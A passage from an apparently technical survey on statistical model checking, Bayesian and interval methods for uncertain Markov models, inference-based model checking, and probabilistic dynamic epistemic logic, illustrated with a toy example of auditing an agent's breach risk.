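For $\sigma^2 = 2$ this is $1 + h^2$, so the expected value of $X^2$ grows whatever the step size, although it is constant in the original system. The chain also records $X$ only at the end of each step, so it can miss a brief excursion past 10. Neves and colleagues warn that choosing suitable steps can be as hard as treating the continuous system directly, especially when a system can make infinitely many jumps in a finite time, as an idealised bouncing ball does.

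The other obstacle is the size of the grid. An object with three coordinates of position and three of velocity needs $10^{12}$ cells if each coordinate is divided into 100. A proof needs no grid. The argument with $X^2$ covers every noise level up to $\sigma^2 = 2$, every starting point between −1 and 1, and unlimited time, and it takes one line of algebra once someone has thought of using $X^2$.

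## Probabilities estimated from data, from 2002

The methods so far take a model's probabilities as given. For a real agent, someone has to estimate them, usually from a log of past work. Suppose a log covers 300 visits to "working" and contains no breach. A model builder who copies the observed frequencies into the table enters 0 where the reviewed agent has 0.01. A model checker then correctly computes a risk of exactly 0 from that table, but the result is unreliable because the estimate is wrong.

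One response is to test the formula on sampled runs instead of using the table. Another is to keep the table and compute how uncertainty about its entries affects the answer.

### Testing a formula on sampled runs

Suppose an auditor can run the reviewed agent, or a simulator of it, as often as she likes. Each run satisfies the formula or fails it, so sampling runs is like tossing a coin whose bias $p$ is the probability she wants to know. Let $\hat p$ be the share of $n$ independent runs that satisfy the formula. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is far from $p$:

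$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes 18,445 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a model with a billion states needs no more runs than one with four. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent only about doubles the number of runs, to about 38,000, but halving the permitted error quadruples it.

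Often the auditor only needs to know whether $p$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and then she can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, brought this idea to temporal logic in 2002, with a sequential test that Abraham Wald had published in 1945. The test compares two values on either side of the threshold, $p_0 = \theta + w$ and $p_1 = \theta - w$. After $m$ runs, of which $d$ satisfy the formula, the auditor computes how much better $p_1$ explains the data than $p_0$ does:

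$$\Lambda = \frac{p_1^{\,d}\,(1-p_1)^{m-d}}{p_0^{\,d}\,(1-p_0)^{m-d}}.$$

She declares the requirement violated when $\Lambda$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, declares it met when $\Lambda$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise samples another run. (The 2002 paper prints the two verdicts the wrong way round.) To a close approximation, the chance of rejecting a system with $p \ge p_0$ is at most $\alpha$, and the chance of accepting one with $p \le p_1$ is at most $\beta$. If $p$ lies between $p_1$ and $p_0$, either verdict is acceptable.

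Suppose the reviewed agent has to avoid a breach with probability at least 0.98. With $w = 0.005$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.01$, the test stops when $\Lambda$ rises to 99 or falls to 1/99. A run without a breach multiplies $\Lambda$ by $0.975/0.985 \approx 0.99$, and a breach multiplies it by $0.025/0.015 \approx 1.67$. So 451 clean runs in a row are enough to conclude that the agent meets the requirement, and each breach adds about 50 to that number. The agent's true probability of a breach is 0.0125, for which the test takes about 1,240 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 4,200. If the true probability is close to the threshold, the sequential test averages about 4,000 runs and loses most of its advantage. It also has no upper limit on the number of runs, although Wald described a way to set one.

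Younes and Simmons sometimes state the guarantee as a limit on the probability that a formula is false once the test has accepted it. Wald's test instead limits the probability of accepting a formula when it is false. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 meets the requirement and the test wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 agents, it accepts the one that meets the requirement and about ten that don't, so an accepted agent probably doesn't meet it. Limiting the probability that an accepted formula is false requires a prior probability that the formula is true.

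The test needs only sample runs, so it also works for systems that have no practical exact algorithm, such as machines with several clocks whose waiting times follow arbitrary distributions. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* explains that the tool's simulator generates runs from the text of a model without constructing the state space. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* gives an algorithm for when only a fixed log is available, but recommends sampling on demand wherever possible, because that gives the user full control over the probability of error.

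### Rare events, unbounded formulas and schedulers

If a breach has probability $10^{-6}$, a sample of 18,445 runs will almost certainly contain none. The resulting estimate of 0 is well within 0.01 of the truth, but cannot distinguish one breach in a million runs from one in a billion. Estimating a small probability $p$ to within a tenth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about $384/p$ runs. That is about 30,000 runs for the reviewed agent and 384 million for $p = 10^{-6}$.

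Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating a different chain in which breaches are common. For example, the simulator can raise the chance of a breach per attempt from 0.01 to 0.5 and count each simulated breach on the first attempt as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a breach. The average then equals the original probability. But the correction uses the original transition probabilities, so it can't be used for an agent one can only observe.

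Formulas without a deadline cause a different problem, because they can remain undecided as a run continues. After a run has alternated between "working" and "check" for 20 steps, "eventually breach" could still turn out to be true or false. This hardly matters for the reviewed agent, because fewer than one run in ten million lasts that long. But the idle agent from the discussion of value iteration ends a run with probability $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per step, so its runs average five million steps. An observer who sees only the steps can't tell whether such a run will ever end. Younes and Simmons therefore require a deadline on every "until" and leave CSL's long-run operator to future work.

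Nested probability bounds multiply the number of runs needed. To test whether the next state probably has a low risk of a breach, the auditor has to sample many runs from each next state she reaches. If each test takes 1,240 runs, the total is about 1.5 million. The inner tests may also give wrong results, so Younes and Simmons adjust the outer test to allow for a known rate of these errors. They think the increase in runs is tolerable in practice because CSL formulas rarely nest probability bounds more than once.

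To sample runs of an MDP, a simulator needs a scheduler to make the choices. If the scheduler tosses a fair coin between proceeding and rushing, the simulator would estimate a risk of about 0.033 for the reviewed agent, which is correct for that scheduler but below the maximum of 0.05. Sampling schedulers as well as runs and keeping the highest risk found gives a lower bound on the maximum but no upper bound. A model with 50 two-way choices has $2^{50}$ schedulers without memory or randomness, and perhaps only one of them is dangerous, so sampling can easily miss it.

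### A prior on the probability

In 2009, Jha, Clarke and colleagues replaced Wald's test with a Bayesian one in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems*. The auditor starts with a prior distribution over $p$, usually from the Beta family, which includes the uniform distribution and many distributions with a single peak. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, and $x$ of $n$ runs satisfy the formula, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters $x + a$ and $n - x + b$, so the auditor can find it without numerical integration.

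The stopping rule uses the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if $p > \theta$ divided by their probability if $p < \theta$. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the prior probabilities of these two hypotheses, and $F(\theta)$ the posterior probability that $p$ is below $\theta$. Then

$$B = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\left(\frac{1}{F(\theta)} - 1\right).$$

Sampling stops when $B$ rises above a limit $T$ or falls below $1/T$. With the threshold of 0.98, a uniform prior and $T = 1{,}000$, sampling stops after 151 runs if none contains a breach.

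With a Bayes factor of 1,000, the auditor should be about 95 per cent confident that $p > 0.98$, rather than 99.9 per cent, because the uniform prior gives this requirement a probability of only 0.02. The difference is larger in one of the 2009 experiments, where Jha and colleagues accepted after 69 runs the claim that a population model satisfies a formula with probability at least 0.99. If all 69 runs satisfied the formula, the Bayes factor is 101, just above the value of 100 that the statistician Harold Jeffreys called decisive, but under the uniform prior the probability of the claim has risen only from 0.01 to 0.505.

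Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, avoided this gap in one set of experiments by giving the two hypotheses equal prior probability, which makes the Bayes factor equal to the posterior odds. They also proved that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most $1/T$, whatever the prior. The argument resembles Doob's inequality. If the claim is false, the factor in its favour has an expected value of at most 1, so it can exceed 1,000 in at most one case in 1,000. But this error rate is an average over $p$, weighted by the prior. When $p$ is very close to the threshold, the test can be wrong about half the time. Wald's test has the same weakness, but its users can see it because they set the indifference region themselves.

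### What the prior saves

Jha and colleagues compared their Bayesian test with Wald's on three models of processes in living cells. They first adjusted Wald's test until both had nearly the same chance of accepting a formula at each threshold. The Bayesian test usually needed fewer runs, even with a uniform prior. PRISM's statistical engine needed 92,042 runs each time, but it estimated the probability, which is harder than comparing it with a threshold.

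Zuliani and colleagues tested the fuel controller of a petrol engine whose sensors fail at random. The formula requires that the fuel flow never stays at zero for a full second within 100 seconds. With $T = 1{,}000$ and a uniform prior, the tests took between 2 and 1,626 runs. The longest test lasted a little over an hour, with about one second spent on the statistics and the rest on simulation.

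An informative prior reduced one test from 710 runs to 255 and the longest from 1,626 to 1,463. But this prior was based on an estimate of the true probability obtained by sampling the same system. The figures show how many runs good prior knowledge could save, but the experiment as a whole saved none. In the 2009 experiments, a misleading prior made the test less able to separate true claims from false ones near the threshold. Enough data will eventually outweigh such a prior, unless it gives some range of values probability zero, because no data can raise that probability.

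The largest reported reductions in the number of runs are for estimating $p$ rather than testing it against a threshold. Zuliani and colleagues sample until an interval of fixed width contains 99 per cent of the posterior. With a margin of 0.01 on either side, this took 227 runs for a controller that nearly always satisfied the formula and 15,205 for one that satisfied it about 36 per cent of the time. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound they use for comparison requires 23,026 runs, and the two-sided version above requires 26,492.

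Most of the first reduction in sample size has little to do with the prior. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, $p = 0.5$, where results vary most. A statistician without a prior who uses the exact binomial distribution needs 228 successes in a row to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that $p$ is above 0.98, while the Bayesian method needs 227. The Bayesian method's practical advantage is that it adapts to the data, so the user doesn't need to know in advance that $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

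### Uncertain entries in the table

An auditor can use an estimated transition table to answer many questions, including questions about schedulers that nobody has tried, whereas a test on sampled runs can settle only one. However, the table's entries are uncertain. The log has 300 visits to "working" and no breach. Let $q$ be the unknown chance of a breach per visit. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that $q$ exceeds $t$ is $(1-t)^{301}$. This equals 0.05 at $t \approx 0.0099$, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that $q$ is below 0.0099.

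If the reviewer accepts with probability 0.8, the chance of ever reaching "breach" is

$$R(q) = \frac{q}{1 - 0.2(1-q)} = \frac{q}{0.8 + 0.2q}.$$

This function increases with $q$, so with 95 per cent credence the risk is below about 0.0123. The true risk in the running example is 0.0125, so this bound is too low. With $q = 0.01$, a log of 300 visits contains no breach in 4.9 per cent of cases, and the auditor is then too optimistic.

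The chain meets a risk limit of 0.02 if $q$ is at most 0.0161, which has a probability of about 0.992 under the same posterior. The auditor's credence that the next run will end in a breach is the average of $R(q)$ over the posterior, about 0.004. The same average would result from a 1 per cent credence that the risk is 0.4 and a 99 per cent credence that it is 0, so a specification should state whether its limit applies to the average or to the unknown chance itself.

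*Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) applies this idea to systems that learn models of their surroundings while they operate. It points out that statistical verification often relies on a single model, and proposes a test that accounts for uncertainty about the model and lets the user limit both kinds of error. The published evidence is a toy experiment. *Probabilistic relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) expresses lack of knowledge and natural randomness in one programming language, and a proof assistant checks the reasoning. A program can then represent an unknown parameter as a random choice at its start, as the auditor's program does.

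### Interval chains and robust decision processes

An auditor who doesn't want to commit to a prior over the table can give each entry an interval. The result is an interval Markov chain. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the probabilities within the intervals, and the analysis computes the highest and lowest risk that nature can cause. For the highest risk of a breach, the equation for each undecided state is

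$$x_s = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, x_{s'},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the distributions that fit the intervals for $s$. Finding the maximum is easy. Start with the lower end of every interval, then give the remaining probability to the successor with the highest value until its interval is full, then to the next highest, and so on. Value iteration works as before, with this extra step in each state.

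A robust MDP adds the agent's own choices. The agent picks the action with the lowest risk under the worst-case probabilities. Suppose the log contains 300 cases of proceeding and 20 of rushing, with no breaches in either group. The observed breach rate is zero for both actions, but with a uniform prior, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is 0.0099 for proceeding and 0.133 for rushing. The robust policy therefore proceeds, because 20 cases are too few to rule out a much higher breach rate for rushing.

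Now suppose that the acceptance rate is also unknown, and that the reviewer accepted 240 of the 300 pieces of work. Four ways of computing an upper limit on the risk, all at a level of 95 per cent, give very different results:

| Method | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| posterior for the breach rate, acceptance rate known to be 0.8 | 0.0123 |
| joint posterior for both rates | 0.0124 |
| worst case over an interval for each rate, taken from its posterior | 0.016 |
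| worst case over an interval for each rate, from Hoeffding's inequality | 0.105 |

The second method needs a prior but combines the two uncertainties as probabilities. The third assumes that both rates are as bad as their intervals allow. Each interval must hold with 97.5 per cent credence so that both hold together with at least 95 per cent. The last method needs no prior, but it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how little the results vary when breaches are rare. Exact binomial intervals would bring its limit close to the third method's.

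Intervals also lose any connection between entries. Suppose an agent succeeds if one step goes well with probability $p$ and the next with probability $1 - p$, where $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The true chance of success, $p(1-p)$, is between 0.24 and 0.25. If each step has its own interval, the analysis can use 0.4 for both steps or 0.6 for both, so the computed range is 0.16 to 0.36. This range still contains the true chance, but a designer might reject a good system because the lower bound is too low. A parametric Markov chain, whose entries are formulas in $p$, keeps the connection but is harder to solve.

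### Guarantees for learned models

A learning method gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the data, its answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. For a Markov chain with a known set of states, one can estimate $K$ entries of the transition matrix, give each an interval that misses the true value with probability at most $\delta/K$, and compute the lowest and highest risk consistent with the intervals. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all the intervals contain their true values, so the true risk is between these two results. Estimating many entries requires only moderately more observations of each. To get 1,000 entries within 0.01 of their true values, with 95 per cent confidence overall, Hoeffding's bound requires 52,984 observations for each entry, compared with 18,445 for a single entry alone.

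Accurate entries don't guarantee an accurate answer, because small errors accumulate over long runs. Suppose the idle agent has a 0.001 probability of finishing at each step and the same probability of committing a breach. The risk is still 0.5. If the data determine these probabilities only to within 0.0005, the risk can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. It is therefore better for an algorithm to collect data until the computed range is narrow enough than to fix the accuracy of the entries in advance.

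The guarantee also assumes that the states capture everything relevant about the past. If an agent becomes reckless after two rejections, a table with a single "working" state records only its average behaviour, and more data only make that average more precise. Sampling whole runs doesn't require this assumption, provided the runs are independent and the agent stays the same. Choosing states is a particular problem for chains learned from language-model agents, whose behaviour can depend on a long history.

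### Bayesian networks as Markov chains

Model checkers can also do the Bayesian calculations that this kind of learning requires. A Bayesian network represents a joint distribution over many variables as a graph without cycles. A variable's parents are the variables that point to it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The usual task is to compute the probability of a hypothesis given evidence, which is hard in general even though each table is small.

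Salmani and Katoen (2020), in *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking*, translate such a network into a Markov chain shaped like a tree. Their example has four variables: whether a student has prepared, whether the exam is hard, her grade and her mood. One can picture the chain as choosing these values one after another, each with the probability from its table. Both the evidence and the hypothesis then correspond to sets of states, and

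$$\Pr(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{reach a state where both hold})}{\Pr(\text{reach a state where the evidence holds})}.$$

The student has prepared with probability 0.3, and the exam is easy with probability 0.6. A prepared student gets a bad grade on an easy exam with probability 0.5, and a bad grade puts her in a bad mood with probability 0.9. All four events occur with probability $0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.081$. Given that she prepared, the probability of the other three events is therefore $0.081/0.3 = 0.27$.

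A network with 50 yes-or-no variables can produce a tree with $2^{50}$ leaves, so Salmani and Katoen used Storm's decision diagrams. They ran a prototype on a standard collection of networks. It was competitive with a specialised method from AI research on networks up to the collection's "large" category, but the specialised method was better on the "very large" and "huge" networks. The prototype's performance also depended strongly on how many variables the evidence included and where those variables came in the order.

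### Model checking by probabilistic inference

Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021) went in the opposite direction in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*. Their tool Rubicon translates PRISM models into Dice, a programming language for probabilistic inference. In the motivating example, workers at several factories may start or end a strike each day, with probabilities specific to each factory. The goal is to compute the probability that all the factories are on strike at once within a given number of days.

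On this example, Storm and PRISM didn't get beyond 15 factories within the 30-minute time limit, because each combination of strikes has a different probability. A decision diagram for the transition table needs a separate end node for each distinct probability, and with ten factories it has 1.9 million nodes. Yet for a single day, the answer is just the product of the factories' probabilities of starting a strike.

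Rather than storing the transition table, Rubicon stores the set of paths that reach the target. Each random choice becomes a yes-or-no variable, and a binary decision diagram records which combinations of choices lead to the target. The diagram has only two end nodes, "true" and "false", and the probabilities are attached to the variables, so having many different probabilities doesn't make it larger. Rubicon computes the probability of reaching the target by adding up the weighted paths to "true", which takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. Three factories have 64 possible paths over two days, but the diagram stores the parts these paths share only once, and with a suitable order of variables its size grows at most linearly with the number of days.

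Holtzen and colleagues report that Rubicon handled factory models with about ten times as many states as the other tools could. It remained orders of magnitude faster when all the factories depended on the same weather. On Herman's self-stabilisation algorithm, Storm's decision diagrams worked well when all the processes tossed coins with the same bias. When each process had a different bias, the decision diagrams failed at 17 processes, while Rubicon and Storm's ordinary tables were unaffected. In a model of eight queues, Rubicon was faster than the ordinary tables only up to a horizon of ten steps. It wasn't competitive on several standard benchmarks, including NAND multiplexing.

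Rubicon needs a limit on the number of steps, and it can't handle an MDP because Dice has no open choices. *Model Checking with Probabilistic Tabled Logic Programming* (2012) had described the need for a step limit in an earlier family of inference tools. Their decision diagrams can represent only finite sets, but a chain with a cycle can reach its target along infinitely many paths. Even for the four-state reviewed agent, such a tool can compute the probability of a breach within 20 steps but not the probability of a breach at any time, although the two differ by less than one in ten million.

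The method is especially useful when the probabilities are uncertain. Rubicon builds its diagram once, with symbols in place of numbers, and can then evaluate it for any values. For 15 factories, building the diagram took about 40 seconds, and each evaluation took about a tenth of that time or less. An analyst with a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities can therefore sample many sets of values and compute the risk for each without rebuilding the diagram. The reviewed agent needs no diagram, because one line of algebra gives the formula $q/(0.8 + 0.2q)$, which can be evaluated for any $q$.

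## Bayesian updating as a logic, from 2003

An auditor who receives a log updates her credences by conditioning on it. The logics of belief from the 1980s and 1990s can describe her credences before or after this step, but they have no formula for the step itself. Dynamic epistemic logic adds one, treating new information much as dynamic logic treats programs, as an operation that turns one situation into another.

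### Announcements

The simplest news is a true statement $A$ announced publicly, so that everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. The formula $[!A]B$ means that $B$ holds after someone announces $A$. To evaluate it, one deletes every state where $A$ is false and checks $B$ in what remains. If $A$ is false in the actual state, nobody can truthfully announce it, and $[!A]B$ counts as true. An announcement can also be an experiment or any other event that everyone watches together.

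Plaza published the first complete axioms for this logic in 1989. They are called reduction axioms, because each one moves the announcement past one operator:

| Formula with an announcement | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| $[!A]p$, for a basic proposition $p$ | $A \to p$ |
| $[!A]\neg B$ | $A \to \neg[!A]B$ |
| $[!A](B \wedge C)$ | $[!A]B \wedge [!A]C$ |
| $[!A]K_iB$ | $A \to K_i[!A]B$ |

For example, let $h$ mean that Bob's covered coin shows heads. The last axiom turns $[!h]K_{Bob}h$ into $h \to K_{Bob}[!h]h$, and the first axiom turns that into $h \to K_{Bob}(h \to h)$. This formula contains no announcement and is always true, so Bob always knows $h$ after hearing $h$ announced.

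Kooi (2003), in *knowledge, chance, and change*, combined this logic with probabilities. His axiom for credences, which applies if $P_i(A) > 0$, is

$$[!A]\,\big(P_i(B) = k\big) \;\leftrightarrow\; \big(A \to P_i([!A]B \mid A) = k\big).$$

The credence in $B$ after the announcement thus equals a conditional probability held before it. If $B$ is a plain fact about the world, the announcement doesn't change its truth value, and the axiom reduces to ordinary conditioning, so the new $P_i(B)$ is the old $P_i(B \mid A)$.

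If $B$ is about what someone knows or believes, the inner $[!A]$ matters. Suppose Ann tells Bob, "The coin shows heads, and you don't know it." This statement, $M$, is true when she says it, but once Bob has heard it he knows that the coin shows heads, so $M$ is now false. Naive conditioning would set his new credence in $M$ to the old $P_{Bob}(M \mid M)$, which is 1. Kooi's axiom instead uses $P_{Bob}([!M]M \mid M)$, which is correctly 0 because $[!M]M$ is false in the heads state.

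The value of 1 is instead how confident Bob should now be that $M$ was true before Ann spoke. In *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, Baltag and Smets (2008) call revising beliefs about the earlier situation static and revising beliefs about the resulting one dynamic. The two give the same result for plain facts, so textbook problems rarely need the distinction.

### Prior, occurrence and observation

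Announcements are too simple to model the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it, say door 3. The contestant must then decide whether to switch to door 2. Conditioning only on "the car is not behind door 3" ignores how the host chooses a door, and wrongly gives doors 1 and 2 a credence of 1/2 each, so that switching gains nothing.

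Van Benthem (2003), in *Conditional Probability and Update Logic*, proposed a way to update probabilities while the set of states itself changes. Van Benthem and colleagues later developed this into the probabilistic product update, which has three inputs:

- The prior probability $P_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s credence in the state $s$ before the news.
- The occurrence probability $\mathrm{pre}(s,e)$ is the chance that the event $e$ happens if $s$ is the actual state.
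- The observation probability $P_i(e)$ is the probability that $i$'s own observation gives to $e$ being the event that took place.

The states after the update are pairs $(s,e)$ with a positive occurrence probability. The agent's new credence in each pair is the product of the three inputs, divided by the sum of all such products:

$$P'_i(s,e) = \frac{P_i(s)\cdot \mathrm{pre}(s,e)\cdot P_i(e)}{\sum_{s',e'} P_i(s')\cdot \mathrm{pre}(s',e')\cdot P_i(e')}.$$

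(In the full definition, an agent's prior may depend on the actual state, and its observation probabilities may depend on the actual event.) If there is only one event, and it is certain to happen where $A$ is true and impossible elsewhere, the rule reduces to Kooi's.

The contestant sees clearly which door the host opens, so that event has observation probability 1. If the host chooses at random when both other doors are free, the calculation is:

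| Car behind | Prior | Chance that the host opens door 3 | Product | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching wins with probability 2/3. This result depends on the probabilities in the middle column. If the host didn't know where the car was and opened door 2 or door 3 at random, he would open door 3 and find it empty with probability 1/2 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so each of those doors would get a credence of 1/2. If a host who knows where the car is opens door 3 with probability $q$ when he has a choice, switching wins with probability $1/(1+q)$, which is at least 1/2.

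*Updating Probabilities* (Grunwald and Halpern, 2003) traces such mistakes to conditioning in a "naive space" that leaves out the protocol, the rule for how information reaches the agent. Naive conditioning works if the report is equally likely in every state where it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grunwald and Halpern show that it rarely holds.

### A fifty-fifty glimpse

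In the Monty Hall problem, nobody doubts which door is open. To bring in the third input, van Benthem and colleagues imagine a hypochondriac who reads about a disease that affects one person in 100,000. The disease makes a certain gland swell in 97 per cent of those who have it and never in anyone else. He feels the gland and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is swollen. The problem is to work out how worried he should be.

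| State and event | Prior × occurrence × observation | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| disease, swollen | 0.00001 × 0.97 × 0.5 | 0.0000097 |
| disease, normal | 0.00001 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0000003 |
| no disease, normal | 0.99999 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.99999 |

The first two rows add up to 0.00001, so his credence in the disease remains 1 in 100,000. The factor 0.5 appears in every row and cancels. If what he felt had supported "swollen" by 0.9 to 0.1, his credence would have risen to about 9 in 100,000.

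The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different rule for uncertain evidence. It takes as input the new probabilities $q_\varphi$ of some mutually exclusive propositions $\varphi$ that cover all cases, and keeps the old proportions within each:

$$P_{\text{new}}(s) = P_{\text{old}}(s \mid \varphi)\cdot q_\varphi \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in which } \varphi \text{ is true.}$$

This rule can be applied to the hypochondriac, although van Benthem and colleagues don't do so. Only the disease causes swelling, so the probability of the disease is 1 given a swollen gland and about 0.0000003 given a normal one. If the new probability of swelling is 0.5, the probability of the disease is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.0000003$, or about one half.

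The two results differ by a factor of 50,000 because the 50 per cent means something different in each rule. In the product rule, it means that the examination by itself favours neither answer, whereas in Jeffrey's rule it means that the hypochondriac, having taken everything into account, is 50 per cent confident that the gland is swollen. Before he touched it, his credence in swelling should have been about 1 in 103,000. To raise this to one half, he would need evidence that is about 100,000 times as likely with a swollen gland as with a normal one, and an untrained person's vague impression is far weaker than that. The product rule therefore fits the story better, although the story's wording, that he thinks the chances are 50 per cent, sounds more like the input to Jeffrey's rule. The result from Jeffrey's rule also depends on the assumption that healthy people never have swollen glands.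 If 1 per cent of them did, the rule would give about 1 in 2,000.

Jeffrey's rule and the product rule also treat repeated observations differently. Van Benthem and colleagues adapt an example from Halpern in which an object in a dark room has one of five equally probable colours, two of them dark. A glimpse suggests "dark" with probability 3/4. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of a dark colour to 3/4, while the product rule combines the glimpse with the prior of 2/5 and gives 2/3. After a second, independent glimpse of the same kind, the product rule gives 6/7. Jeffrey's rule still gives 3/4 if the input is again 3/4, because that number is meant to include everything the observer has learned so far.

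The same ambiguity can arise in an audit. The auditor is again undecided between an agent that always proceeds and one that always rushes. A clear record of a breach raised her credence in rushing from 0.5 to 0.8. If the record is smudged and favours "breach" by 0.9 to 0.1, the product rule raises it only to 0.56, because breaches are so rare that she should still be only 22.5 per cent confident that one occurred. If she instead treated 0.9 as her final credence in a breach, Jeffrey's rule would give a credence of 0.77 in rushing. An alarm's reported confidence of 90 per cent is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether the figure already includes the base rate.

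Van Benthem and colleagues also define a weighted rule, inspired by Rudolf Carnap's 1952 remark that people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to past experience. It raises each of the three probabilities to a power between 0 and 1, but the logic doesn't determine which powers an agent should use. If all three powers are 1, it is the product rule. If only the observation counts, and the events directly report the propositions in question, as in the dark room, it is Jeffrey's rule. If all three powers are 0, every proposition that the news concerns becomes equally probable, as it would for someone who no longer knows what to think.

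### How completeness follows

The reduction axioms lead to a short completeness proof. Starting with the innermost update in any valid formula, we can use the axioms to move each update inwards until it reaches the basic propositions and disappears. The result is an equivalent formula of the static logic of knowledge and probability. This formula is also valid, so it can be proved from the static logic's axioms, and reversing the reduction turns that proof into a proof of the original formula.

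This works only if the static language can express every translation. A credence after a product update is a quotient of two sums. Multiplying a claim about it by the denominator leaves a linear inequality between prior probabilities, of the kind that Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had introduced. In the Monty Hall case, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ mean that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The claim that $P(c_2) \ge 2/3$ after the host opens door 3 becomes

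$$P(c_2) \;\ge\; \tfrac23\left(\tfrac12 P(c_1) + P(c_2)\right), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad P(c_2) \ge P(c_1).$$

Switching wins with probability at least 2/3 if and only if the contestant initially thought the prize was at least as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1. The static language could not express this condition without linear inequalities.

The axiom also has to cover updates in which the denominator is 0. Van Benthem and colleagues then give every state a credence of 0, so the claim that a weighted sum of credences is at least $\beta$ becomes $0 \ge \beta$. (Their 2008 preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

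The completeness is relative, so any complete axioms for a class of static models will do, as long as the language has linear inequalities and can express the numbers in the update. But proofs in the combined logic cannot freely use the ordinary rule that a basic proposition in a valid formula may be replaced with any other formula. For example, $[!A]p \leftrightarrow (A \to p)$ is valid, but replacing both $A$ and $p$ with Ann's statement $M$ gives a formula that is false when the coin shows heads, because $M \to M$ is true and $[!M]M$ is false.

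### Learning what had probability zero

An agent whose credences are all 0 has no usable beliefs, but agents can't always avoid updating on something to which they gave probability 0. Baltag and Smets argue from a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Suppose an agent believes anything to which she gives a probability of at least 0.999. She then believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she also believes whatever follows from her beliefs taken together, she believes that every ticket will lose, although some ticket is certain to win. The same happens with any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough, so Baltag and Smets equate belief with probability 1. An agent who discovers that one of her beliefs is false then has to condition on something to which she gave probability 0, and Bayes' rule yields 0/0.

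One can escape this argument by denying that people must believe the conjunction of everything they believe. The Lockean thesis, which identifies belief with a credence above some threshold, has this consequence if the threshold is below 1. Demey and Kooi discuss the thesis in *Logic and Probabilistic Update* as one application of these logics. One can also escape the argument by giving probability 0 only to what is impossible. Baltag and Smets object that this turns every belief into knowledge, because an agent could then be certain only of what is true in all the states she considers possible.

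Their own solution takes conditional probability as basic, following Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi. A Popper function $\mu(A \mid B)$ has a value even if $B$ has probability 0. It satisfies $\mu(A \mid A) = 1$, additivity, and

$$\mu(A \cap B \mid C) = \mu(A \mid B \cap C)\cdot \mu(B \mid C).$$

Suppose Alice is certain that Charles took all the money from a box. Her Popper function can still assign probabilities on the condition that he didn't take it all, such as 0.9 that he left all of it and 0.1 that he took half. If she learns that he didn't take it all, these become her credences. When the set of states is finite, a Popper function is determined by the probabilities it gives for each pair of states, conditional on the actual state being one of the two.

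The product update for Popper functions multiplies these comparisons. If prior and news are each certain and contradict each other, the product is 0/0, and Baltag and Smets take a limit that treats the prior certainty as slightly less than complete. The news then wins. Suppose Alice considers only two possibilities, that Charles took all the money or left it, and Bob claims that he left it:

| Alice's credence that Charles took the money | She gives Bob's claim 0.9 | She is certain of Bob's claim |
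|---|---|---|
| 0.99 before | 0.917 after | 0 after |
| 1 before | 1 after | 0 after |

A claim that Alice only partly trusts can increase a doubt she already has, but it can't create one.

A true statement can also mislead someone who is certain of something false. In another example from Baltag and Smets, Charles took the money and Bob has secretly looked into the box. Alice correctly believes that Charles took the money and wrongly believes that Bob hasn't looked, both with probability 1. She then hears the true statement "If Charles took the money, Bob knows it." Since she is more certain that Bob knows nothing than that Charles took the money, she concludes that Charles did not take the money. Baltag and Smets call a belief safe if no true information would make the agent give it up, so Alice's original belief about Charles was true but not safe.

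They proved completeness for formulas about knowledge and safe belief, which contain no numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, it was still an open question in 2016 whether the full language with numerical degrees of safe belief has a complete set of axioms.

### Infinite spaces and disputed truths

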